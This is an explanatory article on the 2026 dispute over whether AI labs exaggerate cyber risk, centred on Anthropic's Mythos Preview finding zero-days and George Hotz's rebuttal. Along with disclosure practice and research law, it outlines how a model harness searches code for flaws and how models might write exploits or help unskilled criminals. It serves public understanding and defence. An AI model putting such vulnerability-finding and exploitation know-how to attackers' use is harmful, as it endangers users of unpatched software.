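# Do AI labs exaggerate cybersecurity risk? The dispute over how easily zero-day vulnerabilities can be found

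## Background: zero-day vulnerabilities and the April 2026 dispute

A zero-day vulnerability is a software security flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. "Zero-day" refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Because no fix exists, anyone who knows about the flaw can try to use it against any computer that runs the software. Spies, criminals and spyware companies use such flaws to get into phones and networks, and security researchers look for them so that they can be fixed.

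On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. George Hotz, the hacker who first unlocked an iPhone, replied that zero-days are "not that hard to find in most software", as quoted in Telecom Live's *Why Anthropic and everyone else 'scared' of the company's latest AI model*. The dispute that followed is about whether AI companies exaggerate the danger of their own products.

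### The life of a flaw

Suppose a four-person firm writes a booking program for public libraries. Members type their name to reserve a book. The programmer sets aside enough memory for a fifty-character name but forgets to make the program reject longer ones. Hardly anyone has a longer name, so the program works, and three hundred libraries install it. If someone typed sixty characters, the last ten would overwrite the next stretch of memory, where the program stores whether the user is a member or a librarian. Nobody notices the flaw for nine years.

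The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines the term slightly more broadly, as any condition that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The library's rule that members may not act as librarians is an implicit policy, because no one ever wrote it down.

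A vulnerability does no harm until somebody uses it. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal. In the library example, the exploit would be a name written so that the spilled characters turn a member into a librarian, who can then read every borrower's address. Most over-long names would only crash the program, and getting from a crash to control takes more work. Modern operating systems have defences that make this harder still, and an attacker may need to chain several vulnerabilities to get past them.

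In the ninth year a student notices that the check is missing. She can tell the firm, tell the world, sell what she knows, use it herself or do nothing. Reporting the flaw privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline is called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The student emails the firm, and one of the four reproduces the crash and decides that it outranks the other work. The firm then adds the check and sends out a new version with a notice. It controls the steps from validation to public awareness, but deployment depends on each library installing the new version.

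There is no clear answer to how long the student should keep the flaw secret, and CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem". If she publishes before a fix exists, she helps attackers more than libraries. Waiting is also risky because someone else may find the same flaw, which researchers call rediscovery. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, gives this as a reason against long periods of secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software Google's users depend on, popularized a 90-day disclosure deadline.

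Once the firm discloses the flaw, it normally gets a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160. The catalogue covers only disclosed flaws, so a rising count may mean that software is getting worse or that more people are looking for flaws.

The library's flaw is now an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still use on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Suppose that 260 libraries update within a month and forty do not. Those forty are in some ways worse off than before, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, see where the firm added a check and work out what was missing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues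 (2026) call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

One Windows flaw went through all these stages. The National Security Agency reportedly kept it secret and built an exploit for it, EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit, and in 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry used it to infect computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's existing fix.

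"Zero-day" also has a narrower sense, and confusing the two has made the dispute harder to follow. Google's threat intelligence group counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. Using that definition, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The library's flaw would be counted only if a thief had used it before the firm released its fix and someone had noticed. Anthropic's thousands are zero-days in the broader sense, flaws unknown to the maker, with no suggestion that anyone had exploited them. Comparing the two counts therefore doesn't show how much AI has multiplied attacks.

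### Who looks for flaws, and how

Software makers search their own code for vulnerabilities, and many pay outsiders to search it too. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities under set rules. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order to US federal agencies, distinguishes this from a plain disclosure policy, which tells outsiders where to send a report and which tests they may run, and need not offer money. CISA notes that payment attracts people who would not otherwise look, but can also bring in more poor reports. It also says that some finders stay silent because they cannot work out whom to tell, doubt that anyone will fix the problem, or fear legal action.

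Academics look for flaws to publish their findings, and some companies trade in flaws. The Zero Day Initiative has bought them from independent researchers since 2005 and reported them to the makers. Other brokers sell to customers who want to use the exploit and therefore don't want the maker to learn of the flaw. One of these brokers, Zerodium, which closed in 2025, once published a price list ranging from $5,000 to $1.5 million per exploit.

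Governments buy exploits as well as developing their own. Among the 2025 zero-days that Google could attribute, Charrier and colleagues for the first time linked more to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. They attributed at least ten to groups connected with China and nine to financially motivated groups. These figures cover only detected attacks, and the most careful attackers are the most likely to be missing. Ordinary criminals more often exploit flaws that already have a patch.

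The oldest way to find vulnerabilities is to read the code. A reviewer picks an input that an outsider controls, such as the name a member types, follows it through the program and asks at each step what the programmer assumed. In the library's program, she would see room for fifty characters and look for the line that enforces the limit. If the maker does not publish its code, she first has to work out what the program does from its compiled form, which is slower.

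The other main method is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge quantities of random or half-random input and watches for crashes. A fuzzer would probably find the library's flaw quickly, since very long names are among the first things it would produce. Fuzzing is much weaker at finding flaws that cause no crash. If the library's password-reset page accepted any answer to the security question, the program would let strangers in without crashing. Researchers call this a logic flaw. Random input may also never produce the rare combination of conditions that triggers a particular flaw. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in a line of video software that, by Anthropic's account, automated tools had already run five million times.

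### How a language model searches

A language model can do some of both. It needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, determines what it reads and checks its output. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple one. They place a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and give the model a paragraph of instructions essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses what might be wrong. It then runs the program to test the guess, adding its own diagnostic code if that helps, and goes back to reading if the guess fails. At the end, it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault and a demonstration.

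With the library's program, the model might notice the fifty-character space, suspect that the program doesn't enforce the limit, submit a two-hundred-character name and see the program crash. A human reviewer works in much the same way, but many copies of the model can work at once. Anthropic's team assigned each copy a different file so that hundreds of them would not all report the same bug. The team first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only lists constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or raw data from the internet gets a 5. The search starts with the files rated 5.

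Finally, a fresh copy of the model judges whether each reported flaw is real and significant, a step meant to filter out trivial findings. For memory errors, like the library's, a separate tool can confirm that the program accessed memory it should not have, which nearly eliminates false positives (reports of flaws that aren't real). Logic flaws can't be confirmed this way. Anthropic also hired security professionals to check the most severe reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers.

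Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. They attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, other developers' models will gain similar abilities as they get better at coding, whether or not the developers want this. Much of Anthropic's case for urgency depends on that prediction.

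### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic published its decision together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations early access to the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Everyone else, including most academic researchers and smaller software firms, could use only the models already on sale. Anthropic recommended that they start using those immediately, since its existing Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities and its main weakness was in exploiting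 them.

Anthropic also withheld the details of the flaws, because more than 99 per cent had no patch yet and describing them would have helped attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the unpublished documents. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can check that it matches its hash and so existed in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash does not show whether the document is any good. They promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw.

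In the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it was not releasing the model generally because of its "large increase in capabilities". In the Glasswing announcement, it argued that others, some of them careless or hostile, would soon have models this capable, and that the owners of important software should use the time before then to find and fix their flaws. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer such models widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. It has since widened access, beginning with about 150 more organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

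Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because a software maker can run a model over new code and fix flaws before any customer installs it. They compare the models with fuzzers, which also caused alarm when people first ran them at scale. Attackers did use fuzzers to find flaws, but defenders gained more in the end, and large projects now routinely fuzz important open-source code.

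They feared the transition. Finding flaws had sped up abruptly, but repair still depended on people with other things to do. On announcement day, maintainers had fully patched fewer than one per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A week later, Goldman (2026) made this mismatch the main story of *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* in *Fortune*. By 22 May, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that verification, disclosure and patching now limited progress, as finding vulnerabilities had before. The library firm would face the same problem. Its four employees could handle one report from one student, but forty valid reports in a week would overwhelm them, and the forty libraries that never update would remain exposed however fast the firm worked.

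Outsiders could check little of this in April. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that Anthropic appeared to be trying to act responsibly, but objected that the public had seen only a selection of successes. Outsiders did not know how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. Schneier and Lie also doubted that about fifty organisations, however well chosen, could stand in for the whole research community, particularly on medical devices and industrial control systems, which few of the partners specialise in. They disliked a private company deciding on its own whose infrastructure to defend first.

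### Two questions in one dispute

Hotz's reply is about how hard flaws are to find, but Anthropic's decision depends on how much danger a model that finds them adds beyond what existing tools and people make possible. Both sides have confused these two questions. Hotz concludes that there is nothing to fear because flaws are easy to find, while Anthropic opens its announcement with the number and age of the flaws, as though finding enough of them established how dangerous the model is.

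Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose any competent student could have found the library's flaw in an afternoon. It still survived for nine years because no competent student had spent an afternoon on library software. A model that can examine every obscure program in use that closely might then add considerable danger, even though each flaw is easy to find. Suppose instead that the flaw was very hard to find, but half the libraries still used their booking program's default password. Thieves would not have needed the flaw, and a model that found it would have added almost no danger.

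## The argument that zero-days are easy to find

### What Hotz wrote

Hotz, who unlocked the iPhone, cracked Sony's PlayStation 3 and now runs the self-driving company comma.ai, made his case in a short social media post in April 2026. *AI Zero-Day Discovery*, by the engineer and blogger Ahmed (2026), reproduces much of the wording. Hotz asked what would happen if he released "one zero day a day until a big new model is released", and whether this would make OpenAI and Anthropic "shut up" about cybersecurity risk. He argued that anyone who wants more zero-days should make hacking legal, and that until then nobody should call the work hard, because "it's just not incentivized". According to Telecom Live, he also said that he could find zero-days faster and more cheaply than Mythos if bug bounty restrictions did not stop him. This was a jibe at Anthropic's own figures, which put the cost of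 the search that found its best-known flaw, a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, at under $20,000.

Hotz had not released anything by 19 April, when Ahmed published, and there seems to be no later report that he did. Ahmed took the offer as rhetorical. He thought Hotz held back mostly because of the legal and ethical consequences of publishing zero-days, and partly because they are hard to find. That is a reasonable reading, since releasing a new unfixed flaw every day would have endangered the software's users, and Hotz could have declined to do that even if he was able to.

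Carrying out the offer would have proved less than it seems to. Hotz could have picked the programs himself, and finding a flaw somewhere is much easier than finding one in the software a particular bank runs. At one a day, he would also have needed almost three years to reach a thousand, while Anthropic was reporting thousands after a few weeks.

### The argument in six steps

Hotz left most of the reasoning to his readers. Spelled out, it runs something like this:

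1. Most software contains many flaws that nobody has found.
2. A skilled person can find one cheaply.
3. Few people look, because using flaws is illegal and finding them pays badly.
4. So the scarcity of zero-days does not show that they are hard to find.
5. So a model that finds them shows nothing alarming.
6. So the AI companies exaggerate the danger.

The first three are factual claims that evidence could overturn. If they are true, it follows that scarcity is no sign of difficulty, since an easy task may rarely be done because few people try it.

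But this only removes one reason to think zero-days are hard to find, and gives no reason to think they are easy to find. For that, Hotz has to rely on the claim that a skilled person can find one cheaply, and whether that is true depends heavily on which software and which person he has in mind.

### Which software, and whose skill

Hotz's claim was about "most software", which includes library booking programs and the programs inside routers and televisions. Anthropic's examples came mainly from the Linux kernel, the major web browsers and OpenBSD, whose developers are known for combing through their own code. Specialists have attacked and repaired these programs for decades, so Hotz could be right about most software and still be wrong about them.

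Apple pays $2 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without its owner touching anything, and Ahmed argues that if such attacks were trivial to find, supply would have pushed the price down. This is a fair argument about iPhones, but it is weak evidence about single flaws, because Apple is paying for a finished attack, which may chain several flaws together and has to work reliably. Nobody offers anything like that for a flaw in a library program. The claim that finding flaws pays badly therefore fits neglected software best, which is also where flaws are most likely to be easy to find. Where the pay is good, people have already found most of the easy flaws.

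Ahmed compares Hotz calling zero-days easy to Tiger Woods saying that golf isn't hard. He guesses that perhaps two hundred people in the world have Hotz's skills, and whatever the true number, Hotz is clearly far above average. Hotz could answer that more people would learn to find flaws if the work paid better. That is probably true over ten years, but training a person takes years, whereas starting another copy of a model takes only money.

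Isaac Evans, founder of the code-security company Semgrep, makes a similar point in the company's *Mythos* (2026). He calls finding vulnerabilities a "semi-rare skill" that has never been in huge demand. He thinks the world has benefited from both the skill's rarity and the limited demand for it, but models make the skill less rare.

Hotz's argument was also limited to finding flaws, whereas Anthropic had announced a model that both found and exploited them. Exploiting flaws may be difficult even if finding them is easy. In one of Anthropic's main examples, the model used a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system to take complete control of a server.

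One of the sharpest criticisms of Anthropic depends on the same distinction. *AI and Security* (Red Hot Cyber, 2026) reported that Marcus Hutchins, the British malware analyst who stopped WannaCry, judged the OpenBSD flaw to be of a type that usually crashes a system without giving the attacker control. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, relayed the point more bluntly, saying that Anthropic had spent $20,000 of investors' money to find a crash and that this class of flaw leads to nothing worse in more than 99 per cent of cases.

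Hutchins can reasonably say that the find was less impressive than it sounded. But if most flaws lead only to crashes, the hard and dangerous part is using a flaw to take control of a system, and the ease of finding flaws is no reason to worry less about a model that can do that part too. Evans thinks the biggest advance in Mythos was in writing exploits.

### "But humans didn't"

The first dismissive take on Mythos that Evans lists is that the vulnerabilities it found are no big deal because humans can find them too. He answers, "But humans didn't." He also argues that finding old flaws is impressive because people tend to find the easy ones early, so the flaws left in twenty-year-old code are, on average, harder to find than those in code written yesterday.

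Hotz can reply that a flaw may also survive because nobody looked for it. He is right that age alone proves nothing, since its weight as evidence depends on how hard people searched in the meantime. The library's flaw survived for nine years, but no one examined the program, so its age is no evidence that it was hard to find. The twenty-seven years in OpenBSD are better evidence because its developers kept examining their code, though it is hard to know how many people read the relevant lines carefully. The sixteen-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg falls in between, because automated tools kept missing it but a person reasoning about the code might have found it sooner, if anyone had tried.

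Evans also responds to a version of the argument closer to Hotz's own, that the labs are merely spending money on searches nobody else cared to pay for. He answers that $20,000 is, by his rough estimate, not far from what a flaw like the one in OpenBSD would sell for. He also expects models to get cheaper while human labour gets more expensive. This concedes much of Hotz's point, because if Evans is right, part of what is new about the model is its price.

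But even if humans could have found these flaws, that doesn't mean they would have. If Hotz is right that neglect has kept most flaws hidden, then neglect has also protected the software's users, as it protected the libraries, and a model that can search cheaply and without tiring removes that protection. His explanation for why zero-days are scarce is therefore a reason to take the model more seriously, although he uses it to argue the opposite.

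Justin Elze (2026) makes a similar argument in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, though he is otherwise unimpressed by the alarm. He argues that the industry has relied on attackers being inefficient more than it likes to admit, and that this protection is shrinking.

Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a model from last month or last year could perhaps have found the flaws Mythos found, but a model from five years ago could not have. Someone can therefore accept the sceptics' claim that Mythos is nothing special among current models and still be alarmed by how much all of them have improved.

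### Unskilled criminals

Law and poor pay can explain why honest researchers don't look for flaws, but they explain much less well why criminals don't. A ransomware gang is already breaking the law, and it could make a lot of money from a secret way into ten thousand companies. If gangs could find zero-days easily, they would be finding them constantly. Ordinary criminals more often use flaws that already have a patch, so either they can't find zero-days or they don't need them.

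If most criminals can't find zero-days because they have little technical skill, a model that supplies the skill removes what was holding them back. The least skilled stand to gain the most. People often cite criminals' lack of skill as reassurance, but it is reassuring only while skill takes years to acquire. So someone who believes both that experts find zero-days easily and that most criminals are incompetent could use those beliefs to argue for Anthropic's caution.

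There is some evidence that many cybercriminals really are incompetent. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh describes a study of cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Sellers advertised "dark AI" products supposedly built for crime, but these had little impact. Many members tried ordinary tools such as ChatGPT and Claude and posted excitedly about them, but most lacked the basic skills to use them effectively for crime. They used them instead for hobby projects and the tedious administrative work of cybercrime.

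Both sides can cite this evidence. The forum members had little skill, as the objection to Hotz supposes. But three years of access to language models had not made them skilled, and a tool that only experts can use well does little for beginners.

Newer models seem to demand less skill. *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*, a Reuters analysis by Vicens from May 2026, quotes an experienced researcher with early access to Mythos, who said it finds more than earlier models from a weaker prompt. *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, by Fernholz in *TechCrunch*, describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, pointed an OpenAI model at some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it for others at least as bad. Two hours later he had one that could have let attackers take over servers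 running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He called it extremely convoluted and hard for a human to find. Justicz still brought some skill to the task, since he already knew the code and could recognize a serious flaw.

The skill beginners lack most may be judging whether an exploit is good. The threat-intelligence firm Intel 471 predicts in *How Much Does Anthropic’s Mythos Change Enterprise Security?* (2026) that writing exploits will take less skill, but that inexperienced criminals will be unable to tell good AI output from bad, so many of their exploits will be poor or will not work at all. Evans's account of how models work gives some reason to doubt that this will hold them back for long. A model that can run the target program can test its own exploit, even if the criminal does not understand why it works. This requires a copy of the program, which is easy to get for popular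 software but can be hard to get for specialised systems.

A better objection is that unskilled criminals have been able to rent skill for years. Elze recalls exploit kits, which were ready-made packages for breaking into computers through their web browsers. One of them, Blackhole, was cheap to rent, and its customers did not need to know how it worked. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) describes an underground economy in which criminals buy malware and much else as a service, usually because someone has already built a better product than they could build with AI. A model therefore has to be compared with what criminals can already buy, and by that standard it adds less than it would for a criminal working alone. It still adds something, because a capable model can look for vulnerabilities in whatever program the victim uses, while a kit contains only the exploits its author included,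 and a patch can disable one of those for every customer at once.

The best reply on Hotz's behalf is that the risk lies in using a flaw rather than finding it, since a criminal who gets a zero-day from a model can still go to prison for using it on someone else's computer. The zero-day also doesn't hide what the attacker does next. As Hutchins puts it, attackers who use one "still land on infrastructure you control". They have to steal passwords, move between machines and copy files, and defenders can detect all of these.

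The claim that prison deters attackers is the weaker half of the reply. Ransomware gangs already break the law for a living, so the threat of prison clearly isn't enough to stop them, and governments that hack have even less to fear. The reply does work for some people, such as an angry former employee who has the motive but has never had the skill, because the law would still deter them.

Detection is a stronger reply, because defenders can spot an intruder inside the network however the intruder got in. But Hutchins's own essay shows that detection often fails. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. Many organisations take days to fix the problem after an alert. Hutchins wants them to react less and prevent more, for instance by keeping passwords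 where an intruder cannot read them. This would make a zero-day much less useful to intruders. Most organisations have not done it yet, and the owner of a phone infected with spyware has no security team to do it for them.

### Break-ins without zero-days

The other possibility was that criminals don't look for zero-days because they don't need them. Many practitioners believe this, and unlike Hotz's argument, it would hold even if zero-days were very hard to find.

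Hutchins holds a view of this kind, but he also nearly agrees with Hotz about incentives. In April, according to Red Hot Cyber, Hutchins argued that flaws persist because the people who could find them have too little reason to, not because they lack tools. Reading code with AI still costs money, so he expected little to change unless the funding did. He also said that attackers mostly rely on phishing and other ways of deceiving people, so new scanning tools do not fundamentally change the balance of power. In September he went further, writing that ransomware gangs could automate much of their work with a simple script and no AI, but have not bothered because they already succeed so often. He called zero-days and AI-powered attackers a distraction from the basic defences that would stop both.

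Hutchins bases some of this on more than a decade of examining criminals' own systems, which few people get to do. Flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his practical advice but objects to how he reaches it. Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but gives little weight to its figure of an 89 per cent rise in attacks by criminals who use AI, even though both come from the same data. His claim that few attackers are adopting AI rests largely on what he has been able to see.

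But others share his view. Elze, who also works in the industry, lists the usual ways ransomware gangs get in: stolen passwords, phishing, exposed remote access, and known flaws that nobody patched. "Infinite bugs were never the issue," he writes. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Vicens that adversaries had become very good without AI. Niels Provos, a security engineer, told Resilient Cyber, an industry newsletter, that companies already have more vulnerabilities than they can manage, so a flood of new ones does not change their strategic position.

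The ease of breaking in with stolen passwords is a better reason for calm than the claim that flaws are easy to find. A model that finds zero-days adds little risk for a company that criminals can already enter with a stolen password. But this argument depends on what attacks cost today. Criminals use stolen passwords because they are cheap and they work, and Elze's history of exploit kits shows that criminals also used browser exploits in bulk when those were cheap. The kits declined when browser makers removed the weakest components and Windows became harder to exploit. If models make exploits cheap again, criminals will have good reason to go back to them. This is why Elze, though impatient with the panic, thinks that slow patching and systems exposed to the internet have become more dangerous. In the same article that called the early fears overstated, Vicens noted that Google had just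 detected a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale.

The argument is also weakest for people who have followed Hutchins's advice. An attacker trying to get into a well-run bank, or a careful journalist's updated phone, may find that passwords and old flaws no longer work. A zero-day may be the only way left, so a model that makes zero-days easier to find could matter most to the people who have been most careful.

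Evans rejects Hotz's reasoning but shares some of his impatience. In April Evans answered the dismissals one by one and said he was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access. He had something to gain from the alarm, since his company sells a tool for finding flaws and he told readers they would probably need to spend more on that kind of work. Yet in May he told Vicens that, although Mythos was a real technical advance, what was known about its use outside the laboratory did not justify the scale of the response.

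## What the law forbids and allows

Hotz says zero-days are scarce because few people look for them, since hacking is illegal and the pay is poor. The legal reason is hard to test as he put it, because "hacking" covers several acts that the law treats differently. The student in the library example could install and study the booking program on her own laptop. If the firm keeps its code secret, she could take the compiled program apart, although the licence forbids it. She could also try a sixty-character name on a real library's website, sell an exploit, or use one to read borrowers' addresses.

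Using an exploit that way is a crime almost everywhere, but in almost any country she can study a program on her own laptop without committing one. If the program is open source, its authors have already given everyone permission to read, run and change its code.

### Taking apart closed software

Many licences for closed software forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form. Anyone who does it anyway breaches a contract and can be sued, but breaking the licence is not in itself a crime. American courts have enforced such clauses, including a federal appeals court in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). European law is more permissive. A 2009 EU directive voids any clause that stops a lawful user from observing, studying or testing a program as it runs, but it allows reconstructing the code itself only for a few purposes.

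Copyright law adds a second obstacle when the maker has locked the software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Phones, games consoles and cars have such locks. Without an exemption, a researcher who got past the lock on her own device to look for flaws would often break the law. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one for good-faith security research has applied since 2016. It covers devices that the researcher lawfully acquired and systems whose owner agrees to the testing. It does not allow her to distribute a tool that lets others break the lock, and it does not protect her if the maker sues her over the licence.

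The exemption lapses unless someone asks for its renewal. In September, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclose.io project, which drafts legal terms for disclosure programmes, reported four petitions to renew it for another three years. One came from the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, and another from MEMA, a trade association of vehicle suppliers. Nobody had filed an objection, and the bulletin described renewal as likely.

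### Sony's suit against Hotz

Hotz has been sued under these laws himself. In January 2011, when he was 21, he published a secret key from the PlayStation 3, followed by software that let owners run their own programs on it. Within days Sony sued him in a federal court in California, along with members of fail0verflow, a group that had shown weeks earlier how badly Sony had protected its keys. Sony's claims included breaking locks, distributing tools for breaking them, breach of contract and, oddly, unauthorised access to a computer, even though the computer was a console Hotz had bought.

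Later that month Judge Susan Illston ordered Hotz to stop distributing the software and to hand over his computers and storage devices. Another judge let Sony demand records that could identify visitors to Hotz's website. The two sides settled that spring. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on getting around the protections in Sony's products, and no court decided whether he had broken the law.

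So a company can make research very costly without winning its case, which is a large part of what researchers mean by legal risk. The case is weaker as evidence about scarcity, though. The law did not stop Hotz from finding the weakness, and Sony sued him for publishing it. He was also not doing security research as the copyright exemption defines it, since he wanted owners to be able to run what they liked and had no interest in getting the weakness repaired. The exemption would probably not protect someone who released the same software today. Six months before the suit, the Librarian of Congress had exempted people who unlocked their own phones in much the same way, but not people who unlocked consoles.

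Companies still bring such cases. In July 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a researcher, Mario Del Gaudio, to take down an article and code describing a flaw in some iPhones that Apple cannot patch. Magnet Forensics had sued them, alleging that the work came from a secret technique Del Gaudio saw while he was its contractor. Paradigm Shift says the research was independent. The judge relied on trade-secret and contract law. *Policy Pulse* points out that existing protections for researchers deal only with anti-hacking law, so they would not have helped. A researcher who had never worked for Magnet would have much less to fear from such a claim.

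In both cases the trouble started with publication, which is what Hotz was offering to do every day.

### Testing other people's systems

The law restricts searchers most when the software runs on someone else's computer. The student can download the booking program, but she can test a library's live website only by sending it input and seeing how it responds.

The main American law here, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. It also lets victims sue. If entering a sixty-character name gave the student a librarian's access to a live system and she opened a borrower's record, she would have gone beyond her access, even if she meant well.

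The Act's reach was unclear for decades, and some prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of use was enough to violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held, six to three, that this did not violate the Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The Court left open whether a written rule can put something off limits without a technical barrier. The ruling helps a researcher who breaks a website's terms by using a false name, but it doesn't help the student, because the library uses technical means to keep members out of the librarians' records.

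In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research. Before bringing any charge under the Act, prosecutors must consult the department's specialists in computer crime.

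That protects the student if she is careful, but only against federal prosecutors. The policy has no effect on civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, and states have their own anti-hacking laws. A later administration could withdraw the policy. It was still in place in August 2026, but researchers were asking Congress that summer to write the protection into the Act. A presidential memorandum in August did not change the Act.

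Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as formalizing the department's longstanding informal practice. If so, federal prosecutors posed little threat to honest researchers even before 2022, and uncertainty and fear of civil suits probably deterred more of them than prosecution did.

### What a safe harbour promises

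Companies that run bug bounties try to reduce that fear with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules and act in good faith (Woolslayer, 2025). Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies. In *A Safer Future for Security Research*, he concedes that the promise leaves researchers exposed to legal action by anyone who did not make it.

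In the library example, the firm can promise not to sue the student, but it cannot promise on behalf of the three hundred libraries, the company that hosts their websites, or a prosecutor. If the firm's programme covers only its own demonstration site, a test on a real library's site falls outside the safe harbour even though the software is identical.

The rules also limit what she may do on the systems they cover. Programmes commonly forbid tests that could disrupt the service, and ask searchers to avoid other people's data and to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. Most over-long names would crash the booking program, so the obvious test might break the rules. She might also have to stop before learning whether the flaw leads to anything worse than a crash, which determines how serious it is.

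This supports Hotz's complaint, reported by Telecom Live, that bug bounty restrictions stop him from outpacing Mythos. The complaint is fair when he is testing a company's live service. If he downloaded a program and attacked his own copy, a bounty programme's rules would affect only whether he got paid for what he found.

### Britain and Europe

Researchers in Britain have less protection than those in the United States. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no defence for people who acted to improve security. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after his research was wrongly linked to WannaCry. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, has said the Act has a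 "chilling effect" on legitimate research, according to the defence think tank RUSI.

RUSI's history of attempts to reform the law consists mostly of promises. The government announced a review in 2021. In 2023 Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, recommended a legal defence for researchers. In January 2025 Vallance, by then a lord and a minister, rejected amendments to create one because they might open a loophole. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged reform again that December, and in May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included it in a National Security Bill.

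The defence the government is considering is very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on people briefed on the proposals, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems by British nationals with a particular accreditation. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold it. They would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real, though system owners usually want proof before they act. They would also have to do the testing themselves, so it is unclear whether they could use an AI system.

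Officials reportedly fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The worry is reasonable, but industry groups answer that the United States, Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands all have less restrictive laws and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. By early September 2026, even a House of Lords amendment that would only have required ministers to report on the need for a defence was still waiting for debate, and the 1990 Act applied unchanged.

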